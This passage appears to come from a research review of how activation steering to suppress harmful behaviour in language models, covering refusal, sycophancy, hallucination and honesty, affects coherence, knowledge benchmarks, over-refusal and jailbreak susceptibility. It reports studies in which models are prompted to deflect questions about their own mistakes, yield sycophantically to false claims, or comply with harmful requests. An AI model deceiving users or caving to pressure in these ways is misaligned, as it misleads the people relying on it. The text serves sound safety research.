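The paper's own method, REINS, suppresses some features and amplifies others. It finds the features that most support the beginning of the reply the unsteered model would give, and zeroes them. It also amplifies refusal features during the first part of the new reply. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

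| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe reply | Broken text | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Refusal feature only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 49.9% |

With the refusal feature alone, harmful replies fell by 25.3 points, but broken text rose by 18.7 points and refusals fell slightly. So about three quarters of the apparent improvement was broken text. This test was harder than the original because Ding and colleagues used a base model, which rarely refused requests, and revised their requests until the model gave harmful replies to most of them.

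REINS produced real refusals, but it lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 4.6 points and led to more refusals of harmless versions of the same requests. The method had to both suppress harmful features and amplify refusal features. Suppression alone often led to safe replies that weren't refusals, and amplification alone left many replies harmful.

The gate compares the model's activations on the prompt with a pattern typical of harmful prompts, and applies REINS only if they are similar enough. This removed nearly all of the loss on MMLU-Pro and returned over-refusal to near its original level. So most of the damage REINS did on harmless prompts came from applying it where it wasn't needed. Null-space methods address the same problem by leaving activations on harmless inputs almost unchanged.

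How well gating works depends on the accuracy of the signal that controls it. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe, which avoided much of the damage to other abilities. But the classifier missed some harmful prompts, so the refusal rate rose by 27.6 points instead of 37.7.

### Does the type of harm explain the cost?

The type of harm helps explain which side effects appear. Toxicity is often a matter of wording, and a model can express much the same content more politely. Hiring bias depends on information about race and gender that the model doesn't need to judge a CV. But for every request, a model has to decide whether to refuse. Making refusal more likely will affect harmless requests too unless the intervention distinguishes them from harmful ones, much as making "I don't know" more likely can remove right answers along with wrong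 ones.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can refuse more harmless requests even when its general ability is intact. The method edits only the weights in circuits linked to refusal, for one category of harm at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU scores rose by 1.4 to 5 points, and GSM8K scores stayed within 2 points of the original. The refusal rate for harmless requests still rose from 1.4% to between 3.4% and 11.4%, depending on the category.

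O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a Phi-3 feature with no obvious connection to safety, which made the model talk about Western philosophy. Benchmark accuracy sometimes fell even more than it had with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The type of harm therefore doesn't explain the large losses on general tests, which probably came from forcing a feature to an unusually high value.

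We can't use these studies to rank toxic, biased and dangerous output by the cost of suppressing it, because they used different models, methods and tests. Even if someone suppressed all three in the same model, it isn't obvious how large a reduction in toxicity should count as equal to halving the number of dangerous replies.

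## Which losses do standard knowledge tests miss?

MMLU, a multiple-choice test, can miss a sharp decline in the quality of a model's longer replies, as well as changes in its attitude to users, politics or dangerous requests. Many of the interventions described so far had little effect on MMLU scores, and researchers often take stable scores as a sign that a model's abilities are intact. Researchers who looked for the changes that MMLU can miss found many, some in behaviours with no obvious link to the one they were steering.

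### Right options, broken text

To answer an MMLU question, a model only has to get one token right, the letter of the correct option. Suppose it gives the right letter a score of 8 and the next best letter a score of 5. If steering shifts each score by up to 1, the right letter still has the highest score.

A long reply has many more chances to go wrong than a one-token answer. If steering raises each token's chance of making the text incoherent from 0.1% to 1%, it spoils about one more one-token answer in a hundred. But the chance that a 300-token reply stays coherent falls from 74% (0.999³⁰⁰) to 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). In practice the drop may be larger, because the model continues from its own text, and one odd phrase makes the next more likely.

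Izawa and colleagues measured this mismatch in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models toward and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist "loser" persona. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the judged coherence of the models' writing had collapsed. The table shows scores for single replies that Qwen gave to a question about recycling household items when prompted to be funny.

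| Steering towards humour | Humour score | Coherence score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

By a steering strength of 2.0, the reply was mostly the word "like". Its humour score had also fallen, so stronger steering no longer even made the reply more humorous. Traits differ in how soon this happens. A reply steered towards passion still had a coherence score of 91.9 at a strength of 1.0.

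Perplexity was a poor indicator of lost coherence. In Qwen, it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell much more in one of them. In Llama, it tracked coherence more closely, but not exactly. Izawa and colleagues had the unsteered model score the steered text, the version of the measure that can give repetitive text a good score. IFEval scores also changed too late to warn of the collapse.

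MMLU scores may have stayed stable partly because of how they applied the vector. They steered the response tokens, and if they did the same on MMLU, the vector acted on little more than the answer letter. Bhandari and Wade's MMLU scores stayed flat for a similar reason until they steered every position. We therefore can't tell how much of the mismatch is due to knowledge surviving steering and how much is due to barely steering the model during the test.

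Gemma 3 12B, however, stayed coherent when Izawa and colleagues steered its attention outputs, even at the steering strengths that maximised the trait.

### Suppression and amplification

In both models and for all six traits, coherence fell earlier and more steeply when Izawa and colleagues amplified a trait by adding its vector than when they suppressed it by subtracting the vector. Subtraction damaged coherence only when it was stronger than needed to suppress the trait. This is probably because subtraction moves a model towards the neutral replies it usually writes, while strong amplification produces activations that rarely or never occurred in training.

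So we shouldn't use the collapse in the table to estimate the losses from suppression. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable even when zeroing the heads most responsible for the traits sharply reduced those traits.

But suppression can damage coherence too. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models while they ran. At the highest strength, every trait score was below 6%. Coherence was above 89% in five of the six combinations of model and trait, but it fell to 40% for hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B. Before steering, the models had shown these traits only 4% to 34% of the time, so there was fairly little to suppress.

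### When stable scores say little

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report a second case of stable scores in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models and checked their general abilities on MMLU and TriviaQA. The check covered three behaviours, each steered in both directions. The table gives the largest change in either direction, in percentage points.

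| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest change | TriviaQA, unsteered | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 12.3 | 18.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 3.2 | 62.8% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 1.5 | 64.2% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 0.0 | 33.7% | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 8.5 | 47.0% | 3.7 |

The detailed results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that steering preserves general ability. They describe the changes as typically below 5%, which is true of ten of the twelve figures, but all six steered settings lowered Llama's MMLU score, by 3.6 to 8.5 points. Gemma's score of 22% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of knowledge.

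By contrast, Qwen2.5 7B's largest change was a 12-point improvement. Steering is unlikely to have taught the model enough facts to explain this. Tang and colleagues measured scores of around 70% on fine-tuned versions of the same model, so the unsteered score of 46.1% probably reflects trouble with the answer format, which some of the vectors reduced. Each of the four Qwen models also has the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, at every setting. Even a harmless intervention would normally change a few answers, so the vectors may not have affected this test at all.

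The same kind of steering made the models considerably easier or harder to jailbreak, depending largely on whether the steering vector pointed against or along the direction linked to refusal.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to find changes of this kind. It combines 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, hallucination, bias, reasoning, social behaviour such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgement. They steered the models on one area at a time and measured the effects on the others. The main experiments used five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

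They measured success as the share of the remaining gap that steering closed:

effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model avoids hallucination on 60% of questions before steering and 70% after, the effectiveness is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. Side effects are measured by entanglement, which is the square root of the average squared change across the datasets outside the steered area. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points. An ordinary average would be 5, so entanglement gives extra weight to large changes. A rise of 20 points would give the same result, so entanglement doesn't distinguish losses from gains.

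The benchmark includes two kinds of hallucination, inventing facts and misusing a supplied passage. The first is tested with questions based on Wikipedia. None of the methods reduced it much in Gemma or Qwen, but two of them raised Llama's accuracy by roughly half. The second kind, which includes answering a question when the passage doesn't contain the answer, was easier to reduce, though the best method differed between models. When Siu and colleagues combined the two kinds, four of the five methods had negative effectiveness in Gemma, meaning that the settings that had looked best on the validation questions made the model hallucinate slightly more on the test questions.

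When a passage contains made-up facts, the benchmark counts answering from the passage as a success, while Gao and colleagues counted it as over-compliance. An intervention that made a model rely more on its memory would therefore score well in their experiment and poorly on the benchmark.

Successful reductions in hallucination usually had small side effects, but some were large. Steering Gemma and Llama to use passages better caused big swings in their reliance on stereotypes and in their political answers. Gemma became more likely to agree with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the largest political shifts from hallucination steering were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Nothing about using a passage properly would lead us to expect a political shift, let alone shifts in opposite directions.

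Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap in every case, partly because the models already scored well. It also changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In one version of the experiment, Qwen relied less on stereotypes but was worse at rejecting toxic statements about demographic groups. A single bias test could have missed this.

Reasoning scores would have shown almost none of this. Whichever area Siu and colleagues steered, entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. For social behaviour and for moral and political judgement, it was over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Some of that entanglement is probably noise. Each social test has only about 110 prompts, so one changed answer moves the score by almost a point, and because the changes are squared, random rises and falls don't cancel out. The benchmark also cuts replies off at 64 tokens,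 which would hide much of the slow breakdown in coherence that Izawa and colleagues saw.

### A map of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how common side effects are without choosing in advance where to look. They listed 67 behaviours, from empathy and thoroughness to refusing harmful requests, and built a difference-in-means direction for each. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, between 47 and 52 of these directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers then steered along each direction that worked and had a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, score every reply for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

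They used 96 prompts, from vague requests to borderline dangerous ones, and generated four replies to each prompt at each of five steering strengths. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. Each entry in the matrix of side effects is the average slope multiplied by the width of the range of strengths. For example, if steering for thoroughness moves the empathy score from 2.0 to 2.5 across the range, the entry for that pair is 0.5.

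Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

Many of these side effects are part of one broad change. A single pattern, mostly the difference between expansive and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90. This could hurt a student, though someone who wanted a quick answer might prefer it. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects.

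Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like these. Evaluations of models steered to disclose uncertainty, in the hope of reducing hallucination, should therefore also measure thoroughness.

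The opposite signs also explain why comparing directions predicts side effects poorly. The cosine between directions A and B is the same in either order, so it can't predict that one effect will be positive and the other negative. In tests by Ong and colleagues on held-out behaviours, ordinary cosine similarity explained 1% to 19% of the variation in side effects. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but they chose it after seeing the results.

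Similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict effects on refusal either, although it predicted jailbreaks well in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and prompts, and borderline requests may test something different from deliberate attacks. Either way, a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is weak evidence that an intervention doesn't affect refusal.

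Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast using only ordinary, unsteered text. They first fitted a linear map W that predicts the activations of a later layer from those of the layer where they steer. They also trained a probe r to recognise each behaviour in that later layer. The predicted effect of steering along v is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

The map estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much that changes the behaviour. The forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. Predictions based on which behaviours tend to change under any steering identified the largest effects more accurately.

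Predicted and measured side effects correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, although the measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9. The predictions could help researchers decide which behaviours to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

### Steering during training

Tang and colleagues also found side effects in preventative steering, which other researchers had recommended because it preserves MMLU scores. In this method, researchers fine-tune a model on data that would teach it a bad trait, add the trait's direction to the residual stream throughout training, and remove it before using the model. Because the added direction already supplies the trait during training, the weights change less to produce it.

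The table shows how refusal changed when they did this with hallucination. For each fine-tuned model, it gives the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled in HarmBench, a set of tests for dangerous behaviour.

| Model | Trained without steering | Trained with the strongest steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

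The hallucination score, which steering was meant to reduce, stayed at 70% or above in all three models. Most of the change in refusal came at low steering strengths, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. As the strength increased, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. Anyone who ran only those two tests would have concluded that steering had few side effects and missed its largest effect, the change in refusal.

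In this case the side effect looks welcome, but training on hallucination data seems to have badly damaged refusal. Llama fulfilled 61% of the harmful requests after that training, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data, so steering may mainly have prevented the damage. The models could also have refused more harmless requests, but Tang and colleagues didn't report how often they did.

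Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects on safety, and whether safety appeared to improve, worsen or stay the same depended on the benchmark. In Llama, the share of HarmBench requests fulfilled rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. These changes are small and each result comes from a single training run, so they may be noise. In Qwen2.5 14B, though, XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%, the HarmBench rate ended where it had started, and the score on a third test of harmful replies fell from 67% to 61%.

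### Can we trust the judges?

Most of the losses that MMLU misses show up only in free-form text, which another model usually has to score. If the judge overrates all replies equally, the error cancels when we compare a steered model with the original. But steering changes the style of the text, and a judge's errors may depend on style. Izawa and colleagues noticed that replies with low coherence scores often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially when they steered towards humour, passion or sycophancy. If a judge gave lower scores for capitals alone, it would overstate the damage from steering.

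Three people compared pairs of replies and agreed with the judge about which was more coherent 91.7% of the time. But every pair set a reply that had scored above 80 against one that had scored between 10 and 30. The check therefore shows that the judge can distinguish intact text from badly broken text, but not whether a fall from 92 to 85 is real, and differences of that size matter for a claim that suppression does little damage. The judge was also instructed, inconsistently, to count hallucinations against coherence but ignore whether the answer was correct.

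Agreement between two judge models is limited evidence that their scores are right, because both can misunderstand a term such as "thoroughness" in the same way. When Ong and colleagues had a second model from a different developer rescore some of the replies, the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.93. One of the researchers also rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and met the team's target of 0.70 for only four behaviours. These figures are rough because each is based on just 20 replies, and the human ratings started from drafts by a language model, which could have biased them.

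Judges also need a separate category for incomprehensible replies. Li and colleagues had theirs label these replies and left them out of the jailbreak rate, so they didn't count as refusals.

### How the choice of strength hides losses

Researchers chose steering strengths differently in each of these studies, which affects what they could find. Siu and colleagues picked the setting that worked best on validation questions, but rejected any that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. When they dropped this rule, steering against hallucination became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. The rule applies only to the model's prediction for the first token of its reply, so a setting that makes the text deteriorate later could still pass.

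Ong and colleagues used the widest range of strengths at which every sampled reply passed a check for broken text. The check allowed perplexity to rise by at most 20% and required at least 30% of the content to be distinct, which guards against repetitive loops. Nearly all the side effects in their matrix therefore occurred at strengths that would have seemed safe to a researcher who checked only fluency.

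A rule like this is sensible, but it has the same problem as the choice of λ for the H-Neurons. If researchers reject every strength that lowers MMLU by more than 1 point, a loss of less than 1 point isn't evidence that the method is harmless.

### A minimum set of tests

MMLU is still useful as a quick check, because a large fall is a clear sign of damage. For a claim of low cost, the losses described so far suggest that researchers need at least these tests:

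| Test | Loss it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Replies of several hundred tokens, scored for coherence and repetition | Text that breaks down after a good start |
| Factual questions with free answers, counting right, wrong and declined separately | Lost knowledge, and over-refusal of questions the model can answer |
| Mathematics problems with written working | Errors that build up over many steps |
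| Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous | Over-refusal of ordinary users |
| Harmful requests from at least two benchmarks | Weaker refusal |
| Cases where the suppressed behaviour would be right, such as accepting a valid correction | Loss of a useful ability along with the failure |
| Sycophancy, thoroughness and a few other behaviours that change easily | Side effects outside the target |

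Researchers should run all of these tests at a strength that achieves the claimed suppression, with the vector active at every token where it would be active in normal use. They should run the same tests on random controls. They should also check some of the judge's scores, using pairs of replies that differ by about as much as the loss being measured.

The tests also have to be large enough to detect small losses. Suppose steering flips 5% of a model's answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so a measured loss of zero is compatible with a true loss of up to about 1.4 points. With 100 questions, the limit is about 4.4 points, which is too large to support a claim that steering lowers accuracy by less than 2 points.

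## How much does the cost depend on where, when and how one intervenes?

Choosing better where, when or how to intervene can remove most of an intervention's measured side effects. In Llama 3.3 70B, two ways of steering towards honesty had nearly the same effect on one honesty test, but one lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points and the other by about 3. Few comparisons are this clear. Some of the methods with smaller side effects also suppress the failure less, and one method that seemed to reduce hallucination with almost no side effects made models overlook objects that were there.

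### Where: three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream has side effects because the stream combines everything the model has computed so far. A difference in means taken there may include unrelated information, which steering then adds or removes along with the trait. They therefore looked for the place where a trait's direction first appears.

They computed a difference-in-means direction at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward step, then compared these directions across layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction in the residual stream changed gradually until the attention step of layer 20, changed sharply there, and then stayed almost constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp change came at layer 14. Steering the output of one step at a time strongly raised the trait scores only at these attention steps, except for hallucination in Qwen,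 where the effect came at layer 19.

They then gave each head in the layer a score:

score of head i = (dᵢWᵢ) · D

Here dᵢ is the difference in means for the head's own output, Wᵢ is the matrix that writes this output into the stream, and D is the same difference for the whole attention output. D is the sum of dᵢWᵢ over all heads, so the scores add up to the squared length of D and each score measures one head's share of that total. In each model, three heads scored much higher than the rest. For hallucination in Qwen, Izawa and colleagues steered three different heads, in layer 19.

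They compared five sites: the stream after the feed-forward step, the stream after the attention step, the attention output, the three heads, and the three heads plus one or two whose output opposed the trait. For each site, they found the best trait score it could reach while keeping coherence above a given level, and averaged this over levels from 80 upwards. For example, if the levels run from 80 to 90 and a site can achieve a suppression of 90 with coherence up to 85 but only 60 above that, its score is 75. This method limits the loss of coherence and compares the suppression, which is the reverse of measuring cost at equal suppression.

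In the main version of this score, the three heads ranked first in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. All three Llama exceptions involved amplifying a harmful trait. A more cautious version of the score gave these results for suppression, where higher is better.

| Site | Qwen, sycophancy | Qwen, hallucination | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
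| Stream after feed-forward | 73.2 | 33.6 | 42.2 | 13.7 |
| Stream after attention | 83.8 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 41.8 |
| Attention output | 80.6 | 37.1 | 58.2 | 47.2 |
| Three heads | 90.1 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 89.9 | 46.0 | 68.9 | 71.3 |

These large differences have little to do with location. A head's output reaches the residual stream only through the fixed matrix Wᵢ, and the model adds the attention output to the stream straight away. Adding a constant vector to three heads therefore has exactly the same effect as adding a particular vector to the stream just after the attention step. Four of the five sites differ only in which vector the researchers add at that point. The heads probably do better because a vector built from three heads leaves out whatever the other heads and the earlier layers contributed. If so, steering the residual stream with the heads'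 vector could give the same benefit.

The comparison may also put the residual stream at some disadvantage, because Izawa and colleagues appear to have steered all five sites in the layer that worked best for attention outputs. In Llama this was layer 14, but in earlier tests they had steered the residual stream at layer 16, which previous work had found most effective.

A bigger limitation is that system prompts induced the traits. For hallucination, the prompt encouraged the model to make up facts. The three heads may only pass on such instructions. If so, suppressing them would do little to stop a model from inventing a fact because it doesn't know the answer. The hallucination columns also have a problem because the coherence scale counts the absence of hallucinations as part of coherence.

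The ablation test described earlier supports the claim that the heads matter for induced traits. Trait scores fell sharply when Izawa and colleagues zeroed high-scoring heads in Qwen's layers 20, 15 and 19, but zeroing those in layers 24 and 18 made almost no difference. IFEval, coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable at least until the team added layer 19's heads to those being zeroed. But zeroing random heads also left all three scores stable. A model with 784 heads can probably lose a few of almost any kind without much effect on MMLU, so the stable scores are weak evidence that these heads are separate from factual knowledge.

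Steering the attention heads to suppress a trait also best preserved MMLU scores, IFEval scores and perplexity. But when Izawa and colleagues amplified evil, sycophancy or hallucination, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. They infer that harmful replies depend partly on the same circuits as factual reasoning and instruction following. Their method may also be harder to apply to other models, because they found such heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B.

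### When: leaving some tokens alone

Ordinary steering changes every token, including those that show no sign of the failure. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two methods that change only some of them. They trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest replies, which gave them a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. If a token's amount along v, ρ = h·v, is above m, both methods leave it alone. If it is below m, they apply one of these rules:

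Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): h becomes h + (s − ρ)v

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): h becomes h + 2α(m − ρ)v

StTP moves every such token to the same target s. StMP moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so with α = 1 the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below. The table gives an invented example with m = 0, s = 5 and α = 4, the value of α used in the honesty experiment.

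| Amount along v before | After StTP | After StMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 5 | 0.7 |
| −3 | 5 | 21 |

The two methods differ most on tokens just below the boundary, which StTP pushes a long way and StMP barely moves.

To test honesty, Herbster and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B in the system prompt that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. They also instructed it to deflect questions. The user then asked about the mistake, and a judge scored how fully the model admitted it. They also ran MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. The table includes uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token.

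| Method | Honesty, own test | Honesty, MASK | Coherence, own test | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 53.6% | 94 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | 89 | about 69% |
| StTP | 77 | 81.2% | 87 | 65.8% |
| StMP | 62 | 75.5% | 89 | 78.9% |

On the paper's own test, StMP had the smallest MMLU loss but also restored the least honesty, so the other methods might have lost as little on MMLU at weaker settings. MASK gives a better comparison because StMP and uniform steering, at the same settings, scored within 2 points of each other on it. StMP lost 3 points on MMLU and uniform steering lost about 13, so roughly 10 points of the larger loss came from the method rather than from a difference in honesty.

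Leaving some tokens alone doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general abilities. Under honesty steering in Llama, StTP lost 16 points, more than uniform steering did. According to Herbster and colleagues, many neutral tokens in Llama fall near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treats them as dishonest. The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies, although they calculated that deviation from whole-reply averages, which vary less than single tokens do. When they steered towards compassion, where the two kinds of reply were easier to separate, StTP lost 4 points, StMP almost none and uniform steering about 7. In a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, StTP preserved general abilities even under honesty steering, but it restored less honesty than uniform steering (66 against 80).

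StMP's advantage on MMLU didn't extend to the steered replies in the honesty test, where it and uniform steering both scored 89 for coherence. With compassion, StMP scored 95 and uniform steering 87. Over ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply stayed stable only under StMP. Under uniform steering it rose from about 4% to 18%, and a single-turn test would have missed most of that rise.

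All these figures come from steering both the prompt and the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, honesty reached just 38 to 42 with the three methods. Much of the effect may therefore come from weakening the instruction to deflect rather than from making the model more honest. That can't explain all of it, though, because the same direction also reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25% in a copy of the model that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made misaligned.

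### When: a gate for medical questions

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) used the user's latest message to decide when to steer. One detector looks for false claims and another for pressure, and each gives a score from 0 to 1 that scales the strength of a push to a few attention heads. The push fades after the first few tokens of the reply. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept only those whose removal weakened the behaviour.

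Researchers tested two models on questions about 200 patient records. After the model's first answer, the user insisted on a false fact in four increasingly forceful messages, ending with an appeal to a doctor's authority. There were three such conversations per record, or 600 for each model. Without steering, MedGemma 1.5 4B gave in at some point in 570 of them. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in earlier in 12. Gemma 3 12B held out longer with steering in 487 conversations and gave in earlier in 48.

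So steering helped about 46 times as often as it hurt in MedGemma and 10 times as often in Gemma. But the 12 and 48 cases where it hurt are ones where sycophancy got worse, so they don't measure lost abilities. The main evidence on lost abilities comes from 625 other questions per model, nearly all ordinary. The gates opened on about 4% of ordinary questions for hallucination and 2% for sycophancy, and the steered answers were nearly identical to the originals, with a similarity score above 0.99. A gate that stays shut leaves the answer unchanged, so this result was guaranteed for most questions. The score would also barely drop if one drug name changed, so it is weak evidence about the few answers that did change.

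The gates were much less selective when the user had a good reason to object. In 100 conversations, Tripathi and colleagues inserted a wrong answer and had the user ask the model to check the record again. The false-claim detector averaged 0.51 in Gemma and 0.99 in MedGemma, and the pressure detector averaged about 0.50 in both. The steering did little visible harm. Gemma never rejected information that was in the record, and MedGemma did so twice. But both models could find the right answer in the record, so a doctor reporting a new allergy that isn't in the record would be a harder test.

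Tripathi and colleagues compare gated steering only with no steering, so their results don't show how much the gate itself reduced the cost. Ding and colleagues provide better evidence because they test REINS with and without a gate. Gating can also add computing time. With gated steering, MedGemma took 1.85 times as long and Gemma 1.03 times, while Herbster and colleagues' simpler rules had no measurable effect on speed.

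### How: scaling or projection?

To isolate the effect of the formula, researchers need to apply different formulas to the same parts. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Perturbation Probing*, came close to this in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They studied five models that answer questions about images. The task was to determine whether an object was in a picture. The absent objects in the questions often appear alongside objects that were in the picture, such as a fork next to a plate.

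They first blurred the model's view of the image with random noise. Then they restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its original output and measured how much the right answer recovered. They assigned blocks with a larger effect when the model had answered correctly to a "grounding pathway", and blocks with a larger effect when it had hallucinated to a "hallucination pathway" of 6 to 30 blocks, depending on the model.

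They then reduced the hallucination pathway's influence in two ways. Scaling multiplied each block's whole output by 0.25 or 0.5. Projection changed only the part of the output along the difference in means between hallucinated and correct answers. They also tried probe-based steering like that of Li, Patel and colleagues, but on attention heads chosen from the whole model, so it differs from the other two methods in which parts it changes as well as in its formula. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the models reported an absent object.

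| Model | Scaling | Projection | Probe steering | Scaling random blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −4.4 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | −2.0 | not tested | −0.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −14.0 | +1.0 | −7.0 | +7.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | −10.0 | +1.5 | −11.0 | +0.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | −6.5 | not tested | −0.5 | not tested |

Projection never reduced hallucination. Liu and colleagues report an average effect of 0.8 points, but that average counts increases and decreases alike. They attribute the failure to the signal being spread across more than one direction. In a typical block, the strongest direction accounts for only 45% to 69% of the variation linked to hallucination, so removing one direction leaves much of the signal in place. Scaling down the block's output weakens the whole signal, but also weakens everything else in that output.

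Scaling lowered overall accuracy by at most 2 points, which Liu and colleagues describe as a minimal cost. But accuracy can hide a large loss here. In the questions they used to choose settings, half of the objects were present and half were absent. If the test questions had the same balance, then

accuracy = (share of present objects recognised + share of absent objects rejected) / 2

and we can work out how many real objects the models stopped seeing.

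| Model | Absent objects reported | After scaling | Present objects recognised | After scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4% | 4.0% | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4% | 4.4% | 88.0% | 73.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6% | 5.6% | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5% | 9.0% | 91.5% | 84.5% |

In every model, recognition of real objects fell by at least as much as hallucination did. Scaling seems largely to have made the models answer "no" more often, much as steering towards abstention makes a model answer "I don't know". This trade-off may be worthwhile if a false "yes" is worse than a false "no".

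The number of blocks scaled also matters. In LLaVA, scaling the ten strongest blocks left accuracy unchanged, while scaling all 30 lowered it by 9 points. By the same calculation, recognition of real objects fell from 82% to about 61% when all 30 were scaled, while hallucination fell by 3.5 points.

Scaling isn't always the better formula either. In InternVL3 8B, probe steering reduced hallucination slightly more than scaling did and lowered accuracy by 1 point instead of 2. To rank the methods properly, researchers would have to compare each method's loss of real objects at the same hallucination rate.

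### How: keeping the length of the activation

Adding or removing a direction usually changes the length of an activation as well as where it points. In the two-number example from the first section, the stream was (4, 3), which has length 5. Projecting out the sycophancy direction left (1.12, −0.84), which has length 1.4. Rotating the stream until it is perpendicular to that direction would give (4, −3), which still has length 5.

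These two resulting vectors point in the same direction but differ in length. Most current models rescale the stream before each attention and feed-forward step, so the next step would receive the same input in either case. But the stream carries the unscaled vector forward, and a later layer that adds a vector of length 1 will turn the short vector much further than the long one. This is a reason to preserve the vector's length, known as its norm.

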